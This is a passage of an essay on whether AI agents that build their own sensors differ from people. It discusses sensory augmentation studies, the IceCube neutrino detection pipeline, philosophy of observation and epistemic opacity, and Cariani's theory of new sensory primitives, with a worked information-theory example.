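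The same doubt applies to AI agents. An agent that draws a spectrogram for a model without audio input is converting a signal into a form the model can take in, as Bach-y-Rita's grid did for blind people half a century earlier.

### Senses that people never had

Sensory substitution replaces a sense most people have. Some animals can sense the Earth's magnetic field, but nobody has reliably shown that people can. König, Schumann and colleagues (2016), in *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies*, gave nine people a belt with a compass and 30 small vibrating elements, of which the one facing north always vibrates. They wore it during all their waking hours for seven weeks, and spent about an hour and a half a day walking, cycling or otherwise finding their way outdoors. Five other people did the same training without a belt.

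The wearers' experience of space changed, but they did not come to feel magnetism. Eight of the nine reported a new sense of space, while none of the control group did. One wrote that "space is getting wider and deeper", and that it now reached past what was in view. On a five-point scale, the wearers' ratings of how well they perceived spatial relations rose by about 0.11 points a week, while the control group's stayed flat. Everyone knew whether they were wearing a belt, so expectation may account for some of these differences.

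The belt had less apparent effect on performance. When König and colleagues led participants along winding paths and asked them to walk straight back to the start, the belt made no significant difference. *Design of embodied interfaces for engaging spatial cognition* mentions a more favourable result with blind people, who were better at pointing back to the start of a complex path when they wore the belt.

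Schmidt, König and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation*, suspected that the paths in the earlier study were too short, since people can keep track of about 20 metres using only the balance organs of the inner ear. They also wanted more participants. They trained 27 people with the belt for six weeks and compared them with 26 people who had neither the belt nor the training. Both groups explored a virtual town for two and a half hours and then took four tests.

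| Test in the virtual town | Belt group's advantage (difference in medians) | Belt during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing north | 80° less error | Off |
| Pointing to a named building | 10° less error | On |
| Putting a building back in its place | 22 metres less error in distance | On |
| Walking to a named building | 44 seconds faster | On |

The first result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers never told the control group where north was. It does show that the wearers had learned the direction and could use it without the belt. The other gains are statistically small and may be partly due to the belt group's six weeks of navigation practice, which the control group did not have.

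Some people have had small magnets implanted in their fingertips. The magnets tug near an electromagnetic field, and the nerves of touch pick this up. *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices* reports that to these people the field around a power transformer feels like an invisible bubble. A wristband can produce a similar effect without surgery and also show which frequencies the field contains.

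Human eyes detect light with wavelengths of about 400 to 700 nanometres, which excludes infrared. Researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China first extended this range in mice by injecting nanoparticles into their retinas. *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision* explains that the particles absorb two or more infrared photons and emit one visible photon, which the eye's light-detecting cells can register. Injection was too risky for people, so the team put the particles in soft contact lenses. In 2025 they reported that people wearing the lenses could read Morse-like flashes from an infrared lamp and tell which direction the light came from. They did this better with their eyes closed, because infrared passes through the eyelids more easily than visible light does.

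The lenses gave wearers only limited infrared vision. According to Scientific American's *New Contacts Let You See Infrared Light*, the images are blurry because the particles scatter light, and the lenses respond only to strong sources such as LEDs. Glen Jeffery, a neuroscientist at University College London, told the magazine that infrared goggles would be simpler for any use he could think of. Dumé (2025), in *New contact lenses allow wearers to see in the near-infrared*, adds that volunteers needed a separate system worn in front of the eyes to tell a triangle from a square. Another version of the particles turned three infrared wavelengths into green, blue and red.

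Fu, Zou and colleagues have since built a 23-gram eyeglass that responds to a much wider range of infrared and shows it in colour (*Multispectral infrared-to-full-color upconversion expanding human vision*, 2026). Long-wave or faint infrared appears red, and short-wave or strong infrared adds cyan. Colour and brightness both depend on how many electric charges the infrared releases inside the device, so a faint short-wave source and a stronger long-wave one could look alike. The signal is useful to the wearer but falls short of full colour vision in the infrared.

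All these devices produce light, vibration or pressure, which people can already sense. In one line of research, scientists change the receptor itself. *Recent advances in photothermal nanomaterials for ophthalmic applications* describes how researchers attached gold rods, which heat up under infrared, to heat-sensitive channels in the light-detecting cells of blind mice. The mice responded to infrared in their behaviour, and the technique also worked in retinas from dead human donors. Nobody has tried it in a living person. Devices that leave the receptor unchanged may provide a new sense or only what Peter Cariani calls a prosthesis, depending partly on how the terms are defined.

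### A sixth digit

Added limbs have worked better, at least in the short term. The Third Thumb, designed by Dani Clode, is a 3D-printed robotic thumb that straps to the little-finger side of the right hand. The wearer controls it with pressure sensors under the big toes. Pressing with the right toe pulls the thumb across the palm, and pressing with the left pulls it up towards the fingers.

*Evaluating initial usability of a hand augmentation device* (Clode, Dowdall and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of such a device on 596 people aged 3 to 96 at a public science exhibition. All but four could wear and control it. They had up to a minute to get used to it, then 60 seconds to move pegs or foam objects into a basket. 98% moved some, at a median of four seconds per object. Left-handers did as well as right-handers, but young children did worse than older ones, and performance declined with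 age among the older adults.

Kieliba, Clode and colleagues, in *Robotic hand augmentation drives changes in neural hand representation*, studied what happens with more practice. Over five days, 20 people used the robotic thumb for about three hours a day, including at home. They learned to build a tower of wooden blocks with one hand, even while solving arithmetic problems, and to touch the thumb to each fingertip while blindfolded. They also came to feel more strongly that the thumb was part of their body.

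A control group of 11 people, who wore a thumb that didn't move and used their own five fingers, outperformed the trained users on nearly every task. The exceptions were tasks in which the extra thumb took over part of the grip and left the fingers free, such as stirring a cup with the hand that holds it. Kieliba and colleagues conclude that people would need long practice to get a real benefit.

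The training also seems to have changed how the brain represents the natural hand. Each finger's movement produces a distinct pattern of activity in the cortex. After five days, these patterns had become more alike for the right hand but not for the left, even though the participants were not wearing the thumb in the scanner. The control group showed no significant change, but the study was too small to establish that the two groups differed.

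Kieliba and colleagues scanned 12 of the users again about a week later, and the patterns had at least partly recovered, though this result was also ambiguous. It is also unclear whether the change is harmful. Finger patterns are more alike in trained pianists than in other people, but they are also more alike in musicians with a disorder that makes them lose control of individual fingers.

Other evidence suggests that the nervous system starts to adjust within minutes. *Emerging of new bioartificial corticospinal motor synergies using a robotic additional thumb* tested people who had just learned to use a different robotic finger. When they imagined grasping an object with it, the signals from the brain to their forearm and hand muscles followed a new pattern.

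The feeling of owning a limb is a poor guide to whether a person's body has gained a tool, and what the person can do with the limb is a better one. In *The Illusion of Owning a Third Arm*, Guterstam, Petkova and Ehrsson (2011) placed a rubber right hand beside participants' real one and got them to feel that they had two right hands. When the experimenters threatened the rubber hand, the participants' skin reacted as if their own body were under threat. But a rubber hand can't do anything, so a person can feel that a limb is theirs without gaining any ability.

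### Extended agent or unchanged user?

In one sense, then, people do add senses and limbs. Clark takes seriously the objection that they are the same people as before, with some new equipment. He distinguishes an agent that has itself been extended from an unchanged agent that uses a tool through an *interface*, a well-defined point of contact where one part can be swapped for another. A person with a stick seems to have two interfaces, one between hand and stick and one between stick and ground. With practice, people stop noticing the first and feel that they are touching the ground.

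Clark decides the matter by how the user succeeds, not by that feeling. Someone who knows that the stick is a metre long and infers that an apple is within range is an ordinary user with a tool, even if the inference is quick and unconscious. In an extended agent, practice has recalibrated the nervous system so that it treats the apple as near, with no inference about the stick. Clark allows that the first kind of user could be just as skilled as the second, so performance alone can't show which kind a user is.

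He illustrates recalibration with an experiment by Carmena and colleagues (2003), who implanted 320 electrodes in a monkey's brain. The monkey learned to move a cursor on a screen by brain activity alone. The researchers then used the monkey's signals to drive a robot arm, and the arm's motion to drive the cursor. The arm added a 60 to 90 millisecond lag, and the monkey's performance collapsed. Its performance recovered after two days, and the researchers recorded lasting changes in how the neurons responded, which they interpreted as the brain incorporating the arm's mechanics.

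Clark concludes that people and other primates are extended agents by nature. The distinction is useful, but part of his evidence is the rake study, which Makin and Krakauer have since criticized. The robot arm experiment avoids some of the problems because it measured control of the arm itself. But a brain can learn to allow for a delay without treating the arm as part of the body, so it is still uncertain how far people meet Clark's standard.

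Clark's standard seems to count against Siderite. When a current AI agent writes a screenshot program, the trained model normally stays the same. The agent works out what the program does and what it can now check from the code and results in the model's input. Clark would class that as skilled use of a tool. A person who has worn a north-pointing belt for seven weeks has a better claim to have changed. An agent whose developers retrained it on its experience with its own tools might qualify, and Clark regards the difference as one of degree. But on his account, an agent does not make a sensor part of itself just by building it.

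### What stays fixed

The premise is better supported for the routes into and out of the brain. The belt uses the skin of the waist, the infrared lenses use the eye's receptors, and the Third Thumb uses the toes. Each of these body parts already has another function. For example, people can use the thumb while sitting or standing but not while walking, because they need their toes to walk.

An implant like the monkey's can bypass the peripheral nerves, but the brain areas connected to them seem to keep their old roles. When researchers electrically stimulated the hand area of a paralysed patient's brain, the patient felt it in the hand, which otherwise had no sensation. Makin and Krakauer argue from many such cases that the function of each cortical area is largely fixed at birth, and that apparent rewiring is usually the strengthening of existing connections. They expect this to limit devices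 that add abilities more than devices that restore lost ones.

The borrowed senses can also take in only limited information. The skin of the back could not resolve even the 400 points of Bach-y-Rita's grid, and the flood of signals outdoors easily overwhelmed users. The added senses that work well carry very little information. The belt indicates one direction, and a vest that the US Navy developed for helicopter pilots puffs air against whichever side the aircraft is tilting towards. Clark reports that the vest lets even inexperienced pilots hover and military pilots fly blindfolded. An AI model's inputs are also limited, for example by the size to which its developers shrink a screenshot, but they can carry far more information than the belt or the vest.

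People need about a minute to manage a first clumsy grip with the thumb, and weeks to learn to use the belt. An agent's new script can be useful as soon as it runs, provided the model can already interpret its output. Training a new projector for GLM-5.2 may be a fairer comparison to a person learning a new sense, since it also took many examples and gave uneven results. Age also affects how easily people learn. Kieliba and colleagues mention people born with a working sixth finger, who control all six normally. The brain is evidently not limited to five fingers, but an adult who straps on a sixth has missed the years when learning to use it would have been easiest.

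Added devices like the thumb and the belt come off in seconds, but the brain can keep its map of an original hand for decades after the hand is lost. Makin and Krakauer describe a man who had lost his hand more than 30 years earlier. When he tried to move the missing fingers in a scanner, each one still activated its own patch of cortex. After a hand transplant, touching the new hand activates the old hand area much as it would in anyone else. Someone who traded hands for nanoneedles, as in Siderite's thought experiment, would probably still have a brain organized for hands decades later.

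## Do scientific instruments already give people new senses?

People have long built devices that detect things no human sense can, so it is hard to maintain that human tools only extend the body people are born with. Siderite mentions neutrino detectors, but replies that human tools still add to senses people already had. This is false if it means that instruments can only do more of what eyes and ears do. It may instead mean that somebody eventually has to look at or listen to the result. That is true of most instruments, but an AI agent also has to take in its results through the inputs its developers gave it.

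### Extending, converting and adding

The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2004), in *Extending Ourselves*, distinguished three things an instrument can do for its user.

- *Extrapolation* extends a sense the user already has. A light microscope, for example, lets the eye make out smaller things.
- *Conversion* turns one kind of signal into another that suits a different sense. Chemists used to recognize hydrogen sulphide by its smell of rotten eggs, and now a machine called a gas chromatograph can show it to them on a chart.
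- *Augmentation* gives access to properties that no human sense detects, as a neutrino detector does.

The same instrument can detect some things that humans can sense and others that they can't. In *Experience Generalized* (2025), the philosopher John Norton recalls working at an oil refinery where the staff had to clear all the hydrogen out of hot pressure vessels before letting oxygen in, because the unit could otherwise explode. The refinery's chromatograph could detect some gases that people can smell, but it also detected hydrogen, which has no smell.

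Siderite's description fits a microscope well, but it fits a neutrino detector badly because the detector doesn't extend any human sense. No improvement in eyesight would let a person see a neutrino. In Adler's terms, detecting some neutrinos differs in kind from detecting none, and people went from none to some by building a machine.

### From a neutrino to a published result

Neutrinos are particles with no electric charge that nearly always pass straight through matter. IceCube, an observatory at the South Pole, uses a cubic kilometre of ice to detect a few of them. *The IceCube Neutrino Observatory* (Aartsen, Ackermann and colleagues, 2016) describes how the builders melted 86 holes in the ice and lowered a cable into each one. Every cable carries 60 glass spheres with light sensors inside, at depths of about 1.5 to 2.5 kilometres.

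When a neutrino does hit an atom in or near the ice, it can produce a muon, a heavier relative of the electron. The muon gives off a faint glow because it moves faster than light does in ice. Software can work out the muon's direction from when the glow reached different spheres. But cosmic rays hitting the atmosphere produce far more muons, so most of the work is discarding events.

Abbasi, Ackermann and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for Neutrino Emission from X-ray Bright Active Galactic Nuclei with IceCube*, searched 13.1 years of data for sources of neutrinos. Their strongest candidate was NGC 1068, a galaxy with a very active black hole at its centre.

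| Step | What happens | What is left | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light reaches a sphere, and the sensor produces an electrical pulse | Mostly noise | Machines |
| 2 | Electronics in the sphere check whether a neighbour on the cable also had a pulse | Full records of matching pulses, brief records of the rest | Machines |
| 3 | Software looks for clusters, such as eight matching pulses within 5 microseconds, and saves each as an event | About 2,700 events a second, or 1 terabyte a day | Machines |
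| 4 | Computers estimate each event's direction and energy and apply about 25 filters | About 15% of events, or 90 gigabytes a day | Machines, with filters that people choose each year |
| 5 | Satellites carry these events to a data centre in the north | The same | Machines, with people managing the link |
| 6 | Analysis software picks out muons from the northern sky, because the Earth blocks muons from the atmosphere on that side | About a million events in 13.1 years, 99.8% of them due to neutrinos | Machines, with software that people wrote and checked |
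| 7 | A statistical fit tests 110 possible sources | About 102 events attributed to NGC 1068 | Machines, with a list that people chose |
| 8 | Physicists study maps and graphs, discuss them and publish | A result | People, using their eyes |

The processing at the Pole takes about 20 seconds. Operators there watch a web page that displays event rates and faults, but nobody needs to look at individual muons. At 2,700 events a second, 13.1 years of data would contain roughly a trillion events. According to the fit, about one in ten billion of them came from the galaxy.

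The fit works as follows. Each of the N selected events has a set of measurements, x, which covers its direction, its energy and the uncertainty in its direction. Simulations supply two probabilities for each event. One, f_S, is the probability of such measurements if the neutrino came from the galaxy, and the other, f_B, is their probability if it belonged to the background. If n of the N events came from the galaxy, the likelihood of the whole data set is

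L(n, γ) = ∏ [ (n/N) · f_S(x_i | γ) + (1 − n/N) · f_B(x_i) ]

The product runs over all the events, and γ describes how quickly the galaxy's neutrinos become rarer at higher energies. The computer finds the values of n and γ that make L largest, then compares that maximum with L at n = 0. For NGC 1068 the best values were n = 102, with an uncertainty of about 25%, and γ = 3.4. Because n is an estimate of the total number of neutrinos from the galaxy, nobody can tell from it which ones they were.

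How convincing this is depends on where people chose to look before the fit. When Abbasi and colleagues scanned the whole northern sky, the strongest spot lay within NGC 1068, but across so many locations, background alone would produce a spot that strong about 8% of the time (1.4 standard deviations, or "sigma"). When they tested only 110 known gamma-ray sources, from a list the team had used before, the corresponding chance for NGC 1068 was about 1 in 30,000 (4.0 sigma). The review *Neutrino Astronomy at High Energies* (2026) still ranks the galaxy as the most significant of these sources.

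### What the human eye adds

The *read-out* is the last step of an instrument, where its result is put in a form the user can take in. For the neutrino observations of NGC 1068, the read-out is a set of maps and graphs. Looking at them adds no information about the neutrinos, because everything they show was already in the computer. A blind physicist could get the same result from a speech program, much as sensory substitution conveys pictures through touch. Physicists need some way to take in the result, but which way they use hardly matters.

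Norton describes how chemists gradually stopped relying on their own senses to make measurements. In 1836 James Marsh published a test for arsenic. The chemist turned any arsenic in the sample into a gas and burned it, watched the colour of the flame, looked for a metallic film on a cold pane of glass and sniffed for a garlic smell. Automatic analysers have since replaced nearly all such tests. In ptychography, a newer kind of microscopy, the instrument records a series of blurred patterns that people can barely interpret, and a computer uses them to calculate a sharp image. Norton concludes that evidence gets its authority from an unbroken physical connection to the thing under study, and that pictures are a convenience for people.

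Others think this gives people too small a part. Collins (2010), in *Humans not Instruments*, calls it a serious mistake to treat instruments as the equals of people in making scientific knowledge. *Knowledge, sensory experience, and sensor technology* similarly argues that measurements mean something only once somebody with the right expertise and context interprets them. IceCube supports this, since people had to decide which sources to test and whether to trust the simulations. But those contributions are judgements, which the physicists could have made from information received through any sense, so they don't make the detector an extension of the eye.

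An AI model that took in IceCube's data would need a read-out too. If each event arrived as one ordinary screenshot, at Anthropic's rate of about 1,200 visual tokens per screenshot, the model would receive 3.2 million tokens a second, enough to fill a million-token input in a third of a second. It would have to rely on triggers and filters, much as the physicists do, and would receive only the data that passed them.

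### Instruments that no person reads

Some instruments act on their measurements without presenting them to anyone. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and turns the heating on, whether or not anyone is home. Similarly, when NASA's Fermi satellite detects a significant solar flare, its alert makes IceCube's computers save an hour of raw data, about 600 gigabytes. This happens about seven times a year. The data usually stay on disks at the South Pole, and the satellite link carries them north only in exceptional cases.

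Other software monitors the pulse rate across the whole detector for a small rise, which could mean that a star in our galaxy has exploded. If the rise is large enough, the software saves the raw data and notifies an international warning network, all within about seven minutes. IceCube also handles some of its own faults. If a data-taking run fails, the control software starts another. If that fails too, it starts a run with parts of the detector left out. It also pages the operators about serious problems.

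People now do less in some of these loops. Observatories that detect gravitational waves, ripples in space from events such as colliding black holes, send alerts so that other observatories can look for a matching signal. Scientists at the IceCube neutrino observatory used to approve every reply by hand. *Results from IceCube Searches for High-energy Neutrinos Coincident with Gravitational-Wave Alerts* (2025) reports that automatic replies cut the median delay from 56 minutes to 22. People still approve an additional notice for the most promising matches.

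In September 2023, machines found and circulated one such match, which led other astronomers to a possible source. The astronomers examined its light and worked out that the match meant nothing, because the source was an ordinary type of exploding star unrelated to the gravitational waves, according to *IceCube Real-time Searches for High-energy Neutrinos Coincident with LIGO/Virgo/KAGRA Gravitational-Wave Alerts* (2026).

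So some human instruments do not lead back to a human sense. A defender of Siderite could point out that people still build these loops for their own purposes and check on them now and then, but the same is true of the agent that made the racing game, which was working for whoever wrote the prompt.

### Observing or inferring

Philosophers disagree about whether scientists observe anything through an instrument like IceCube or only infer it. Bas van Fraassen holds that science aims at theories that are right about whatever people can observe, and need not be right about the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains that he counts only perception without instruments as observation. Hacking's *Microscopes* summarizes van Fraassen's view that we can see Jupiter's moons through a telescope because we could also go there and look, but don't see a paramecium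 through a microscope because we can't shrink to its size.

Van Fraassen thinks a microscope produces an image that is a little like a rainbow. Everyone present can see a rainbow and photograph it, but there is no coloured arch in the sky. He counts something as observable if a person close enough could see it unaided. NGC 1068 is therefore observable, but its neutrinos are not, so what the physicists observed was graphs.

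Grover Maxwell had attacked this sort of distinction between the observable and the unobservable in 1962. *Empiricism for cyborgs* (Toon, 2014) recounts his thought experiment about a human mutant who can see ultraviolet light or X-rays. Maxwell argued that if such a person is possible, nothing is unobservable in principle. Van Fraassen answers that "observable" means observable to us, with the senses we have, so an imaginary mutant is irrelevant.

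Ian Hacking used an example from laboratory practice to argue that we can trust what microscopes show. A machine makes metal grids of the same shape in smaller and smaller sizes, until they are too small to see. Microscopes that work on quite different physical principles all show the tiny grids with the same shape as the large ones. Hacking thought it would be a preposterous coincidence if they were all wrong. Van Fraassen replied that saying we made the grid that shape assumes what is in dispute, and that agreement between instruments need not have a true explanation. His reply is consistent, but it requires more doubt than most working scientists would find useful.

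For an AI that reads a detector's data directly, these views have different consequences.

Paul Churchland asked van Fraassen about a similar case, humanoids born with an electron microscope over the left eye, for whom viruses would seem to be observable. Van Fraassen answered that it depends on whether we accept them into our "epistemic community", the group whose knowledge is in question. Viruses become observable if we do; otherwise the humanoids are "reliable indicators", which is roughly what an instrument is. An AI that reads IceCube's data would be in the same position. As long as it is outside the community, people observe only its reports, whether or not it built the sensor.

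Siderite could still find some support here. Van Fraassen uses the biology of the human body to decide what people can observe, and it is unclear what would correspond to that for an AI. An image encoder only receives files, so either an AI can observe nothing without instruments, or it can observe whatever it or its developers have connected. People don't face that choice, but the contrast matters only to those who think unaided perception has a special authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van Fraassen's view has few adherents.

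On Maxwell's view, an AI with a detector connected to its inputs would be much like the mutant, and it could count as observing neutrinos. People lack that ability only because of the senses they happen to have. On Hacking's argument, a direct connection alone would not give the AI this status. The reason to believe its readings would be their agreement with other instruments that work differently, which is also the reason to believe a person's readings.

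Toon offers a way for people to count as observers too, based on the *parity principle* of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. According to this principle, if we would call a process part of thinking when it happens inside the head, we should also call it part of thinking when it happens outside. If a Martian had a microscope in its head, we would say that it could see cells. A scientist at a microscope uses the same process, so cells should be observable to the scientist too. One objection is that a microscope is not always available and its user may not always trust it. Toon answers that the Martian's microscope might work only after a good meal, and we would still call it part of the Martian's perception.

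An agent's screenshot program and an astronomer's telescope can both be eyes if Toon is right, and both are tools if Toon is wrong. Either way, the comparison gives no reason to think that the agent differs in kind from the astronomer.

### Trusting a method that nobody can follow

Humphreys thought that computers and instruments raise a similar problem. A simulation extends what people can calculate, as a telescope extends what they can see, and in both cases people must decide whether to trust the results. He called this the "anthropocentric predicament", which San Pedro quotes as the problem of how people can understand and evaluate scientific methods "that transcend our own abilities".

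The main obstacle is what Humphreys called *epistemic opacity*. A process is epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if they don't know, at that time, all the elements of the process that bear on what it can establish. It is *essentially* opaque if their nature makes it impossible to know them all. In a review of *Extending Ourselves*, Thagard says opacity can arise because a computation is too fast for people to follow in detail or because no explicit procedure links its inputs to its outputs.

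IceCube uses both explicit rules and machine learning. Its trigger rules are explicit, so a physicist could check any one event by hand, but not 2,700 a second. Abbasi and colleagues also used machine-learning models trained on simulated events, and nobody wrote out the rules those models follow.

Physicists deal with this mainly by testing the system on cases where they know the answer. The team flashes small lights inside the spheres and measures when the light reaches other spheres. Most of the resulting corrections to the cables' recorded depths were less than a metre, but some were as large as 20 metres because a pressure gauge had failed during installation. The team keeps a small copy of the system in Wisconsin, with a few spheres in chest freezers, and tries new software there on recorded data before using it at the Pole. Abbasi and colleagues also compared real events with simulated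 ones and found that they differed by at most a few per cent where there was plenty of data. A wrong assumption could still go unnoticed if it affected the simulation and the analysis in the same way.

This partly answers Humphreys's question. People have long assessed methods they can't follow by checking the results. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, points out that physicists kept using Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate an answer from many random trials, even when nobody could follow them in practice. Humphreys saw early on that the same might apply to neural networks. Such checks work less well when there are no known cases to compare with, which is more likely for a sensor that measures something for the first time.

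Opacity is relative to a particular user, so AI systems have it too. An agent can reread every line of its screenshot program, but it generally can't inspect how its own encoder turns the picture into numbers. People are in much the same position with their eyes and brains. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that some opacity is independent of the user's limits. If so, a more capable AI would face it as well.

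### One person and one AI

No single person could build IceCube, and building it required many other instruments. Its builders drilled the holes with hot water and measured their width with calipers on the drill head. They tracked the cables' descent with pressure gauges and checked the spacing of the spheres with a laser. In some holes they used another laser to map the dust in the ice, because dust affects how light travels. Other people had made all these tools with tools of their own. The 2025 result has hundreds of authors at more than 50 institutions.

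This division of labour also creates opacity, a connection Schliesser draws in *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*. The physicist who runs the final fit probably could not repair a light sensor or write the satellite software, and relies on colleagues who can.

Siderite compares a single person, born with eyes and hands, to a single AI that makes what it needs. This is misleading because it leaves out everyone who helped either of them. A person alone on an island could not build even a simple telescope without first finding a way to make glass. The agent in the racing game likewise relied on software people had made and on a model trained on a vast amount of human writing.

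A fairer comparison is between the agent and a programmer with the same computer. The programmer could write the same screenshot program, though perhaps more slowly, and could also look at the screen without it. IceCube's counterpart would be a large group of AI systems with access to laboratories, factories and a drill. Such a group might well build instruments faster than people do, but the racing game is very little evidence about what it could do.

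Human institutions already do something like what Siderite attributes to AI. The IceCube collaboration needed a way to detect neutrinos from distant galaxies and had none, so it built one. It replaces most of its servers every three or four years, and the detector can keep running when members leave. But the collaboration still depends on the eyes and hands of its current members, as an agent depends on its native interface.

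Telescopes and the chips that run the agent's screenshot program both come from a chain of tools that began when somebody shaped a stone by hand. A defender of Siderite might conclude from this chain that every human instrument ultimately extends the hand. But if that origin makes a telescope an extension of the human body, it also makes the screenshot program the agent built an extension of the human body.

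## When is a sensor new, and when is it a new use of an old one?

Physicists look at IceCube's results with their eyes, and the agent that made the racing game saw its car through an image input that its developers had trained. In both cases, a new device supplied information to an existing sense. Peter Cariani, who studies hearing and adaptive machines, has a theory about when a system gains a new sense and when it only uses an existing one in a new way. The theory also bears on whether AI systems and people could differ radically, as Adler uses the term.

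### What can change in a device

Cariani (1998) divides organisms and robots into sensors, effectors and a coordinating part that chooses actions based on what the sensors register. The sensors determine which basic distinctions the system can make, and the effectors which basic actions it can take. These are the system's *primitives*, which it cannot obtain by combining others it already has.

*Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, by Bird, Layzell and colleagues, gives the example of the Khepera, a small research robot with eight infrared sensors, eight light sensors and two wheels. Each sensor can register 1,024 values, and each wheel motor has 81 settings. The paper compares primitives to letters of an alphabet, which the robot can combine into different words.

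Cariani sorts devices by which of their parts change with experience.

- *Fixed devices* change nothing. Most production-line robots are of this type, and they do their narrow jobs very well.
- *Adaptive computational devices* keep the same sensors and effectors but learn new links between them. One Khepera learned to tell objects that its gripper could lift from objects that were too heavy, going only by their size.
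- *Structurally adaptive devices* also change the sensors, the effectors or the controlling hardware. Biological evolution did this when it produced colour vision and flight.

Both adaptive types need a way to test their performance and feed the result back. In a structurally adaptive device, the feedback can change the hardware, so failure at a task can lead to a new sensor as well as a new response.

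In a later summary of the theory, *The functional organization of self-constructing observer-actors*, Cariani puts virtually all trainable machines among those that learn new links between fixed parts. That fits ordinary language-model training, which changes how the model responds to its inputs but adds no new type of input. Once training ends, the model is more like a fixed device with a long memory. Cariani points out that memory makes a device look autonomous, because its behaviour depends on its whole history and is harder to predict from its latest input. An agent is harder to classify, because it can write a script that changes what the model's inputs depend on.

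A device that can alter its own sensors has a degree of *epistemic autonomy*, Cariani's term for a system's ability to choose what it can sense, independently of its designer. This is most useful when the designer doesn't know which measurements a task requires. Suppose an engineer builds a machine to reject bruised apples and gives it a camera, but some bruises don't show through the skin. The machine will keep accepting those apples, however long it trains, until the engineer notices and adds another sensor. An epistemically autonomous machine would find the sensor it needs itself.

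### The limit on computation

More computation cannot solve the apple sorter's problem. Cariani says that if the information is not in the features a designer provided, no amount of computation on those features will supply it. This point can be stated exactly in information theory.

Let Y be the fact the system needs to know, and let X be everything its sensors have delivered. The entropy H(Y) measures the uncertainty about Y in bits, and for a fair coin it is 1 bit. The *mutual information* between Y and X is the amount by which knowing X reduces that uncertainty:

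I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

If g is any computation on the readings, then

I(Y; g(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. It holds because anyone who has X can work out g(X), so X and g(X) together carry as much information about Y as X does alone, and g(X) by itself can't carry more than the two together. The inequality also holds if g uses random numbers, as long as they have nothing to do with Y.

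The limit also applies to people. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch argued in *Why the Mind Is in the Head* that it constrains even inventive thought, because information cannot increase as it passes through a brain or a computing machine.

Suppose a staircase lamp has one switch on the first floor (X1) and another on the third (X3). The lamp is on (Y = 1) when exactly one switch is up, so Y = X1 XOR X3. A machine has to determine whether the lamp is on, but it can see only X1. Someone out of sight sets X3 by tossing a fair coin.

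The lamp is on half the time whether X1 is up or down. The mutual information I(Y; X1) between the lamp's state Y and X1 is therefore zero, and so is I(Y; g(X1)) for every function g. A machine that observes only X1 will predict the lamp's state correctly 50% of the time, whether it guesses or runs a large model.

Now give the machine a sensor, S, that reports the third-floor switch correctly 90% of the time. If the machine answers X1 XOR S, it is right whenever the sensor is, so its accuracy rises to 90%. The information it has about the lamp is

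I(Y; X1, S) = 1 − h(0.9) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

If X1 is also a fair coin, the new sensor is useless on its own, and all the gain comes from combining it with the old one. This fits Cariani's claim that using new sensors requires new coordination. The machine could also read S three times and go with the majority. If the errors are independent, its accuracy would rise to about 97%. That doesn't violate the inequality, because the extra readings are new data.

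The inequality limits how much information a system has, but computation can still make that information easier to use. Cariani's illustration of the value of a new feature somewhat blurs the difference between adding information and making it easier to use. It plots examples of the letters A and B by two features, and no straight line separates the As from the Bs until a third feature is added. But a classifier that can draw curves might separate them without the third feature, provided the two groups don't overlap. Another independent feature also adds no information for classification if it is unrelated to the classes, although Cariani writes that it always adds some.

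For an AI model, X has to include its training data as well as its latest inputs. So an agent that answers correctly without a new sensor, as GLM-5.2 did on many image questions without the images, has not broken the limit. It may have guessed or already had the information.

### Four ways to alter sensing

Cariani describes four ways for a system to get readings it did not have before.

A *prosthesis*, in his sense, is a device placed between the world and existing senses or limbs, which it leaves unchanged. In a Geiger counter, a part that reacts to radiation triggers clicks. The user's ears work as before, but a click now indicates radiation nearby. The user now makes contact with the world at the far side of the device, as a person does when feeling the ground with a stick.

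*Active measurement* means acting on the world and sensing the result. A camera can't show how much a sealed box weighs, but a robot can push the box and watch how far it slides. While the robot's arm is pushing the box, it can't do anything else. Cariani regards most experimental science as active measurement, because scientists use elaborate procedures to prepare what they want to measure. If the actions can include making and using tools, active measurement can measure anything that science and technology make measurable.

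*New sensor construction* adds a sensor at the system's own boundary. Cariani's biological example is the immune system, which constantly produces antibodies, molecules that recognize foreign substances by binding to them. Mutation varies the antibodies, and the body makes more of the ones that bind well. An independent new sensor adds a dimension to what the system can distinguish without taking over an old sensor.

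In *internalized sensing*, a system makes a physical copy of the world inside itself, then builds detectors for the aspects of it that turn out to matter. For example, sound moves fluid in the inner ear, and hair cells register the motion. Cariani suggests that groups of neurons could likewise form new detectors for patterns in the brain's own activity, which would give a person new perceptual categories without a new sense organ.

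The data-processing inequality applies to these inner detectors too. A birdwatcher who learns to tell two similar songs apart has acquired a category, but her ears already picked up the difference. Perceptual learning resembles the training of an image encoder in this way, since the encoder also develops new detectors for patterns in its input. Cariani has continuous physical processes in mind, whereas an encoder does arithmetic, but neither adds information about the outside world that the senses failed to pick up.

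### Recombining primitives and creating them

In a later paper, *Strategies for creating new informational primitives in minds and machines* (2009), Cariani distinguishes two sorts of novelty. A *combinatoric* system produces new combinations of the primitives it has, like new words written in an existing alphabet. The set of possible combinations may be enormous, but it is closed. A *creative* system produces new primitives, which is like adding letters to the alphabet. Its set of possibilities is open because nobody can list every possible primitive beforehand.

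Cariani proposes that an observer tell the two apart by building a model that predicts the system's behaviour. If the behaviour changes but the observer can still predict it using the same categories, the system has recombined its existing primitives. If the observer needs a new category, the system has created a new primitive. Suppose a robot with a camera starts to avoid radioactive patches of floor that look exactly like the rest. The camera's readings would not predict where the robot turns, so the observer would have to add radiation to the model.

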